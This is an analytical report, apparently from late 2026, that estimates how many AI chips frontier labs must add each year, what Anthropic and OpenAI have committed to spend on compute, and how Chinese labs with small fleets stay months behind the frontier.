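The table assumes that the whole budget goes to renting chips and that the fleet grows at a constant percentage rate. If more of the growth comes late in the year, the same budget pays for a larger fleet in December.

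Based on both power and spending, additions would be roughly 3.7 to 5.2 million H100e, with the fourfold case near the top of that range. That is 1.5 to 2.1 million chips if they are all Blackwells. The actual mix will differ because OpenAI has also signed deals for AMD GPUs, Trainiums and a chip of its own that Broadcom will make.

### Faster chips reduce the count

In the fourfold case, OpenAI would add 3.9 times as many H100e as it did in 2025, but only 3 times as many physical chips. The ratios differ because a GB200 is worth 2.53 H100e, while the chips OpenAI added in 2025 averaged just under 2, since many were Hoppers. A chip twice as fast as the GB200 would reduce the requirement from 2.06 million chips to about 1 million.

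The supplier matters too: adding 5.2 million H100e takes about 2.3 million of Google's TPUv7s or 8 million Trainium2s.

### How long a chip stays useful

Ageing, by contrast, raises the number of chips a lab must add, because the lab has to replace the chips it retires before its fleet can grow. Epoch AI used data on 149 frontier models and 14 commercial chip designs to measure how long each design stayed in use for frontier training. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and counted from a chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it.

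Epoch AI left out any chip design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because a design still in use has not yet trained its last one. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between frontier models trained on the same modern chip were shorter than that.

The median lifespan was 2.7 years across the remaining designs. It was 3.9 years for the five designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100 (the generation before the A100), with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, and 2.6 years for the seven older ones. Epoch AI considers the newer chips more relevant because each trained an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for the older chips. But five designs are a small sample, and nine frontier models whose hardware is unknown could change the result. The method also slightly overstates the time in training, since developers publish a model weeks or months after they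 finish it.

Neither median measures when labs discard chips, because a chip that is too slow for the largest runs can still run experiments or serve customers. For example, most of the GPUs that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 are Hoppers, a generation from 2022.

Even if labs did retire chips this early, replacements would be a small share of yearly additions while fleets grow fourfold a year. If a lab retires every chip at the age of L years, this year's retirements are the chips it added L years ago. In a fleet growing by a constant factor g each year, they equal this year's additions multiplied by g^(−L).

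| Yearly growth of the fleet | Share of additions that replaces old chips, if chips last 2.7 years | If chips last 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2% | under 1% |
| 2× | 15% | 7% |
| 1.5× | 33% | 21% |
| 1.25× | 55% | 42% |
| No growth | 100% | 100% |

Replacing old chips only slightly raises the number a lab must add each year, unless its growth slows. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023 was about 103,000 H100e. If it retired all of that in 2026, it would have to add 5.32 million H100e instead of 5.22 million. It would also need fewer physical chips than it retired, since one GB200 has the arithmetic speed of about eight A100s.

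### What Anthropic has committed to buy

Anthropic's filing is the most detailed public record of a frontier lab's contractual commitments, but press reports have drawn very different totals from it. Forlini put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

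The main reason is that the October version left the total blank, so readers had to build their own from several overlapping figures. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) sets out the parts:

| Part of the filing | End of 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $54.6 billion | $265.6 billion |
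| Leases signed but not yet started | $50.2 billion | $321.4 billion |
| Further minimum obligations agreed after 30 June | – | about $245 billion |

The figures for 2026 add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's total, though some of the money may be counted twice. The filing also estimates that Anthropic will use $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but does not include this in its table of commitments.

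Forlini's total includes that TPU estimate. Forlini describes the other $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that date. Either the $417 billion includes later agreements or the date is wrong.

Anthropic then gave its own total for purchase commitments and leases, which was $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, according to Rijo, and raised it to $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. These figures replace the earlier sums.

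### How much of that is for one year?

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

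Anthropic is already committed to paying $70.7 billion over the next 12 months, 1.8 times the $39 billion annual rate of its computing costs in the third quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those two periods are about seven and a half months apart. If prices stay constant and payments track the capacity in use, Anthropic has contracted for its capacity to grow roughly 2.5-fold a year. It could add more at short notice. But some of the money pays for buildings and power rather than chips, and payments may come before the capacity does.

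Anthropic also signs for data centers long before it chooses the chips. According to the filing, quoted by Global Data Center Hub, the company aims to secure data centers early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies run. The first of these data centers opened in 2026. Forlini gives the rent as $125.2 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year. At $1.10 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 1.9 to 2.6 million H100e, but only once everything is running.

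Some power and facility contracts last 20 years, long enough for several generations of chips, but a contract may add little in the year it is signed. According to capefearadvisors, the data center company TeraWulf reported in a July filing a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver in 2027 and 2028. If filled with GB200s, the site could hold up to 485,000 H100e, but none would count towards Anthropic's additions for 2026.

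Anthropic has similar deals with Amazon and Google. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 GW of Trainium capacity in a deal worth more than $100 billion over ten years, and Google and Broadcom agreed to supply about 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027 to 2031 (terms from Inter Capital). The target for 2026 was 1 GW of Amazon's 5 GW, which would be about 1.1 million Trainium2s, or 750,000 H100e. The H100e figure would be higher if much of that capacity is the newer Trainium3. Google's 3.5 GW averages 0.7 GW a year.

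Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, added up Anthropic's deals and found that its power capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. If that means the end of 2030, Anthropic's power capacity would grow about 1.7 times a year, adding an average of 5.6 GW a year. Capacity measured in H100e would grow faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Even so, the deals suggest slower growth than in 2025, when Anthropic's capacity grew 5.7 times.

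### Renting Colossus

The quickest way to add chips is to rent ones that already work, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June 2026, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic lost the chips this way, they would count as retired even though they still worked.

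SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three and a half times the price SemiAnalysis found for GB200s on long contracts in August 2025. At the same $4.50, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would pay for about 380,000 H100e, enough for the 280,000 at Colossus 1 and another 100,000 at Colossus 2.

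In its amended filing, Anthropic partly blames its third-quarter operating loss on such short-term capacity, which it spent $5 billion on. If the company counts a contract with a 90-day exit as short-term, three months at $1.25 billion a month would account for three-quarters of that spending.

Anthropic later signed more deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029. FutureSearch estimates the payments at $3.1 billion a month from December, enough for about 940,000 H100e at Google's price. Together with Amazon's 1 GW, that would give Anthropic about 1.7 million new H100e in 2026, just under half of the 3.6 million it would need to quadruple its fleet. More TPUs and capacity from other cloud companies will have supplied some of the rest. But Anthropic's bill for the third quarter is more consistent with growth of about 2 to 3.5 times a year than with growth of four times.

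The same deals may have stopped SpaceXAI's own fleet from growing. In September, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. If that figure covers both sites, and Anthropic takes 940,000, Google 280,000 and Reflection about 45,000, SpaceXAI would have about 540,000 left, fewer than the 635,000 it had at the end of 2025, even though its parent company would have added chips very quickly. This estimate is based on one price for all the deals and could easily be wrong by a few hundred thousand.

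### OpenAI's and Meta's plans

OpenAI has published less about its contracts, so its plans are known mostly from its targets for power and spending. It expected to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, and OpenAI ends 2026 with 5.5 GW, it has to add 6.5 GW in 2027. At the GB200's power draw, that is about 3.1 million chips, or 7.9 million H100e. The fleet would then grow 2.3 times in 2027, or more if the new chips do more computation per watt than the GB200.

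In August 2026, OpenAI signed a lease for a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), five times the power of its entire fleet at the end of 2025. The campus could hold 12 million H100e in GB200s, but it will add to the fleet only as each part opens.

OpenAI's spending targets have changed a lot. Fortune (2025) reported commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion for 30 GW. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of computing by 2030, and that a July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that part of the increase could come from adding infrastructure to the definition.

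If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and a total of $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, its spending has to grow about 1.65 times a year, compared with a tripling in 2026. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing capacity could grow about 2.1 times a year on that budget. Growth at a steady rate would bring spending to $366 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue that OpenAI projects for that year. Spending will probably grow faster at first and level off towards 2030.

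Part of the money comes from suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, along with agreements for both companies to supply computing.

Meta's contracts show the difference between a total and a yearly rate on a smaller scale. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to buy about $47 billion of cloud computing from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Spread over five or six years, that is $7 billion to $8 billion a year, enough to rent about 640,000 H100e at $1.34 an hour. Most of that capacity would count as additions in 2026 or later.

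### Keeping pace with whom?

A lab's requirement depends on the rival or the total it compares itself with. Suppose that OpenAI quadruples its fleet in 2026 and the world's computing capacity triples, as it did in 2025. Anthropic and SpaceXAI would then have to add the following amounts, before retirements:

| Aim for the end of 2026 | Anthropic (from 1.19 million H100e) | SpaceXAI (from 0.635 million H100e) |
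|---|---|---|
| Keep its share of the world's capacity | 2.4 million | 1.3 million |
| Stay the same fraction of OpenAI's size | 3.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Match OpenAI's fleet | 5.8 million | 6.3 million |

A smaller lab trying to catch up must add more chips than the leader, because it has to match the leader's additions and also close the gap. OpenAI itself needs 5.2 million chips.

If every lab doubled its fleet instead of quadrupling it, each would need only a third as many new chips and their relative sizes would stay the same. Much of the requirement therefore comes from competition. Slower growth would still leave every lab with less capacity for research and for customers.

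The labs with larger fleets also don't always have better models. Epoch AI wrote in May that DeepMind looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, although DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025 was probably larger than Anthropic's. Meta had almost a million H100e and was spending heavily to catch up. A lab can evidently compete for the lead with two-thirds of the largest fleet. But all five labs at least tripled their fleets in 2025, so that year offers no example of a leading lab staying in front with slow growth.

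A lab signs for capacity a year or more ahead, so it also has to guess how fast its rivals and its own sales will grow. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay its bills if demand fell short. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and by the third quarter it was paying SpaceX for chips because it had not ordered enough in time.

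## How few chips can a lab use and still stay close to the frontier?

In 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai stayed nine or ten months behind the leading labs while doing its research on about 12,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI's fleet averaged about 900,000 H100e that year. A lab that wants to follow the leaders closely at the end of 2026 probably needs at least several tens of thousands of H100e for research alone, because frontier training runs have grown.

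### Four labs with small fleets

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax make models that come close to the leaders' with far less computing. No good public count of chips exists for any of them, but the research spending that Z.ai and MiniMax have published gives a rough idea.

Renting one H100 for a year at $2 an hour costs $17,520. MiniMax's $141 million would pay for about 8,000 H100s for a year, and Z.ai's $216 million for about 12,000. At the prices Denain and Wu consider plausible, $1.50 to $3 an hour, the ranges are 5,400 to 10,700 H100s for MiniMax and 8,200 to 16,400 for Z.ai.

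These figures leave out inference for customers. Both labs spent most of their computing budgets on research, so adding inference raises the averages only to about 10,000 and 13,000. Z.ai can manage with so little computing because many of its customers supply their own chips. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that 73.7% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' infrastructure.

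The Z.ai figure also omits hardware that the company owns. MiniMax rents everything it uses for research.

The largest omission is growth since mid-2025. If each lab's computing capacity has doubled every year since the middle of its spending period, Z.ai would now have about 47,000 H100e for research and MiniMax about 25,000. If their capacity has instead grown as fast as the world's total, about 3.3-fold a year, the figures would be about 120,000 and 59,000. Z.ai could probably afford that, since its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

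Moonshot and DeepSeek have published no such accounts, so the evidence here is their models and chip orders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train. At 15% to 35% utilization, training it in 90 days would take 2,200 to 5,000 H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and it now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips.

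| Lab | Evidence on chips | Research computing | Latest measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 160,000 Huawei chips planned | not disclosed | about 8 months (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | 2,200 to 5,000 H800s for one run | not disclosed | disputed: weeks to 6 months (July 2026) |
| Z.ai | about 12,000 H100e on average | $216 million, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | about 6 months (June 2026) |
| MiniMax | about 8,000 H100e on average | $141 million, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | – |

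Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether "compute-poor" labs, which it defines as having about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, can compete. Z.ai and MiniMax had less than that. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined. If Z.ai and MiniMax split their combined computing spending in the same proportion as their research spending, Anthropic spent at least 16 times as much as Z.ai and at least 25 times as much as MiniMax.

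### How far behind are they?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government office that tests AI models, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had more than ten times better odds of solving a given task than V4 Pro.

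DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of benchmarks explains the difference. On public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench deserves more weight because a developer can't train for an unpublished test.

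In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and said it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

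Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. The figure of nine or ten months given above is based on this comparison.

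Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, but the Chinese labs, which make most of the best open-weight models, may be further behind. Epoch AI also puts the average difference in scores at 8 points and finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that Opus 4.8 was 49 days old at the time, so the ranking suggests a lag of weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

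Other evidence points to a longer lag. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. Cybersecurity is only one field, and K3 may be closer in others. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. That estimate seems the safest, because K3 did best on published benchmarks.

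It is unclear whether the gap is widening. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said it may be, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a slight increase from three months in October 2025. In cybersecurity the gap has narrowed. CAISI found a gap of eight months in April and six in June, which doesn't show widening either, though the two results are for models from different labs.

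A six-month lag also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced more than twice as fast as models without reasoning, which gained 6 points a year.

### What a lag saves in computing

A lab that follows some months behind needs less computing for two reasons. The model it has to match is an older one, which the leader trained with a smaller run, and training methods have improved since then. The combined saving is

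saving = (g × e)^(L ÷ 12)

where g is the yearly growth in the size of frontier training runs, e is the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year, and L is the lag in months.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. The variable e is much harder to estimate, because it depends on which ability is measured and how large the models are. The table shows how many times smaller a follower's training run can be than the leader's current one.

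| Lag | Cost of fixed ability falls 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5× | 2.9× | 3.7× |
| 6 months | 3.9× | 5× | 7.1× |
| 8 months | 6.1× | 8.5× | 14× |
| 12 months | 15× | 25× | 50× |

A lab that accepts a four-month lag saves little computing. If a lab had a tenth of the leader's computing, spent it in the same way and had no offsetting advantage, it would fall eight to ten months behind at the lower rates and seven months behind at the tenfold rate.

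The saving is also temporary. To stay six months behind, the follower has to scale up its training runs about as fast as the leader does, because the model it must match keeps getting larger.

### Better algorithms

Falling costs help every lab, so they can't by themselves explain how a poorer lab keeps up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* proposes judging any method of saving computing by whether it helps poorer labs much more than richer ones. If both save the same proportion, a tenfold gap between them doesn't change.

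A small lab could find better algorithms than the leaders do. DeepSeek has developed several influential ones, including a way for a model to store less data about each conversation and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computing. Having few chips may encourage this kind of work, because it gives a lab good reason to try a risky design that could save a lot of computing. A leader that tried one might waste a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

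But researchers need chips to find out whether an idea works at scale, and the leaders have enough to test far more ideas. Some inventions also save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

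Better algorithms therefore fail the test, and may even favor the leaders. When a small lab publishes its methods, as DeepSeek does, richer competitors can also use them, and on more chips.

### Copying methods

Copying lets a lab skip some of the experiments the leader had to run. A lab can copy by reading papers, hiring people who know what worked, or working out a method from a finished product. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and some used several times less training compute.

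Most research computing goes into experiments, so a follower could save a lot of it by copying other labs. If copying worked well, final training runs would take a larger share of a follower's research budget than of a leader's. MiniMax's share was 2.4 times OpenAI's, but only slightly larger than OpenAI's when its video models are excluded. Z.ai's share was also only slightly larger than OpenAI's. Copying has clearly not removed these labs' need for experiments.

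Copying does only a little better on Epoch AI's test. The leaders can copy too, and more easily, because the smaller labs release so much. Also, even if Moonshot understood a new method on the day a rival released it, a new training run might take three months, and the rival would make further progress in the meantime.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps a follower more than a leader because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. According to Epoch AI, distillation can probably cut the computing needed for broad abilities severalfold, but not tenfold.

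DeepSeek tested the method by training smaller Qwen2.5 models, made by Alibaba, on the outputs of its own R1.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
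| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost less than 5 points in mathematics but 22 in science, so the compute that distillation saves depends on what a lab wants the model to do. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH alone, but only several-fold for GPQA. Evidence on broader abilities is limited. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

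Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough for the R1 experiment. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges could amount to 100 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Fable, they would cost $5 million, less than 4% of MiniMax's disclosed spending on research computing.

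Distillation has limits beyond the loss of ability in small models. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse in practice, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in cybersecurity. A follower still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. It also needs access to the stronger model, which the leader can keep private or sell only to chosen customers. Doing so would cost the leader some revenue but remove the follower's most useful advantage.

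### Narrower goals

A lab can also save chips by working in fewer areas, because it then has fewer kinds of experiment to run. Wu and colleagues found that startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot advertise mostly for people to improve language models or build products on them, while Alibaba and ByteDance also hire for robotics and wearable devices.

A lab that releases its model's weights needs fewer inference chips, because other companies can run the model on their own hardware. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used through the marketplace OpenRouter in one week of July 2026. OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market, since most Claude users, for example, don't go through it. But it shows that a model can have many users without its developer owning all the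 chips that serve them.

A lab can also aim for the cheapest model at a given level of ability instead of the most capable one. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Claude Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lower prices partly reflect thin profit margins, so the price gaps exaggerate the difference in computing. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

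Narrower goals help a small lab more than a leader, which would have to give up products and customers to narrow its own. But they mostly change what the lab is trying to achieve. A lab that offers last year's abilities cheaply may have a good business without being close to the frontier.

### How large a fleet does that leave?

If the largest training run of late 2026 uses 10^27 FLOP, it would take 325,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization. A lab six months behind could manage with 84,000 if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Distillation might cut that by another factor of three to five, to between 17,000 and 28,000.

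The lab also needs chips for experiments. If it does one such run a year and final runs take 10% to 20% of its research chip-hours, its research fleet must average 21,000 to 69,000 H100e. If the leaders' largest run is five times bigger than assumed, which is possible, the fleet must be five times bigger too. The estimate may also be too low because distillation already accounts for some of the general fall in compute needed, so multiplying the two savings counts that part twice.

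Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives some support for savings of this size. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 used 11 times as much training compute as K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only 2 points lower. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls threefold a year, that would account for a factor of 1.7 over this period. Distillation brings the expected saving to 5 to 8 times, leaving a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2 unexplained. The difference in scores or errors in the estimates could easily account for the rest, especially as Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

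### Does efficiency or computing decide?

The best evidence that efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips is that Chinese labs with a twentieth of the leaders' budgets have stayed close to them despite export controls. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month after o1, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that it took a tenth of the training compute. Kimi K3 approached the best American models at least six months earlier than some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips.

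However, K3 is the largest open model ever released, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot may have narrowed the gap partly by using more computing power rather than by needing less.

However, American labs developed every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025. The followers have stayed close only by copying and distilling from the leaders, and none of the methods that help them most would let them overtake the leaders.

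DeepSeek's own models also show how far efficiency goes when training compute barely grows. R1, from January 2025, took 4.0×10^24 FLOP to train, and V3.2, from that December, took 4.2×10^24. V3.2 scored 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index, or about 6 points a year. Starting from the May version of R1 and using the newer version of the index gives about 8 points a year. The frontier gained 14 points a year. At those rates, a lab that kept its training runs the same size would fall another five to seven months behind the leaders every year. The scores are uncertain by several points, but slower progress at constant compute is what one would expect if growth in compute accounts for a large part of progress.

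Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out. The evidence supports that conclusion for labs trying to lead the field, but a lab has evidently been able to stay about six months behind with a tenth of the leaders' computing or less. Staying that close may become harder if AI does more of the research, since the leaders can run more copies of better models.

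### What a shortage of chips does in practice

The followers act as if they are short of chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* says shortages are holding back Chinese AI. According to the analyst Grace Shao, many labs are so short of computing, money and staff that they use them cautiously. Moonshot and MiniMax, which have relied on rented chips, are now hiring people to build data centers.

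The shortage affects serving users, among other things. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI lists the related Ascend 950PR at 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which suggests about 1,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. If the 950DT is equally fast, each chip counts as about 0.5 H100e, and 160,000 chips count as about 81,000 H100e.

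DeepSeek wants more of these chips than Huawei can make. Сизов (2026), *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, adds that shortages of parts such as advanced memory limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026. Huawei also has other customers, so filling the order could take more than a year.

Using Huawei chips for inference can still help research, because it leaves more Nvidia chips free for training. Wu and colleagues think Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, likewise says Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in inference but struggle with training. DeepSeek has tried to train models on Huawei chips but has so far relied on Nvidia's.

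That may change, though reports conflict. One of Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors to expect Huawei training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. In November, the trade publication DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek would train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s (Li (2026), *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or it may intend to train on a different version of the 950.

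DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia site will eventually draw about a gigawatt, roughly half of what OpenAI's fleet drew at the end of 2025. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* says part of the site should be running by the end of 2027. OpenAI's power targets imply it will add about 7.9 million H100e in 2027, almost 100 times the capacity of DeepSeek's Huawei order.

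## Did the 2023 estimate of 25,000 chips a year hold up?

In October 2023, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that 25,000 state-of-the-art chips a year should sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for about five years. So far that has been enough for a lab that stays some months behind the leaders. At that rate, a lab trying to match OpenAI would have had about a quarter of the computing capacity it needed at the end of 2023, and about a fifteenth at the end of 2025.

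### Where the number came from

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) asked whether smuggling could grow large enough to partly defeat American export controls. They defined "large enough" as more than 25,000 chips a year from either of Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and the H100. They said they chose this threshold "somewhat arbitrarily".

Their main reference point was GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on about 25,000 A100s according to an outside estimate. They also listed other evidence on how many chips AI companies had or wanted:

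| Company | Chips | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22,000 H100s | planned cluster |
| Meta | 16,000 A100s | one cluster, begun in 2022 |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI | "tens of thousands" of A100s | one cluster, begun around 2019 |
| Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba | about 500,000 A800s in total | orders for 2023 and 2024 |

Only the Chinese orders show how many chips companies were buying over time. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. Split evenly among the four companies over two years, 500,000 chips come to 62,500 per company per year. Grunewald and Aird warned that the total might be as low as 200,000, which would be exactly 25,000 per company per year. But all four companies also have large businesses outside AI research, so their orders are only a rough guide to what a lab needs.

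Grunewald and Aird wrote in a footnote that they expected requirements to grow, and that smuggling could grow too as the world produced more chips. They were right about supply, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That supports their view that smuggling could sustain a lab, but not their figure of 25,000 chips a year.

Later that month, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a looser figure of "thousands or even tens of thousands" of chips to develop a frontier model. It used 10,000 as the size of a large training cluster. This only weakly supports the earlier estimate, because Grunewald co-wrote both papers and both relied on the same outside analysis of GPT-4. The CNAS figure is also for developing one model, not for running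 a lab for a year. The paper added that China would need enough chips for several labs to keep pace with the United States.

### Buying 25,000 chips a year since 2023

Suppose a lab had bought 25,000 of Nvidia's newest chips every year. In 2023 and 2024 those would have been Hoppers, worth one H100e each, because Nvidia only began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024. In 2025 they would have been GB200s, worth 2.53 H100e each. By the end of 2025 the lab would have had

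25,000 + 25,000 + 25,000 × 2.53 ≈ 113,000 H100e.

| End of year | Lab buying 25,000 chips a year, H100e | OpenAI's fleet, H100e | Lab's fleet as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25,000 | 103,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 50,000 | 384,000 | 13% |
| 2025 | 113,000 | 1.74 million | 6.5% |
| 2026 | 177,000 | 5 to 7 million (forecast) | 2.5% to 3.5% |

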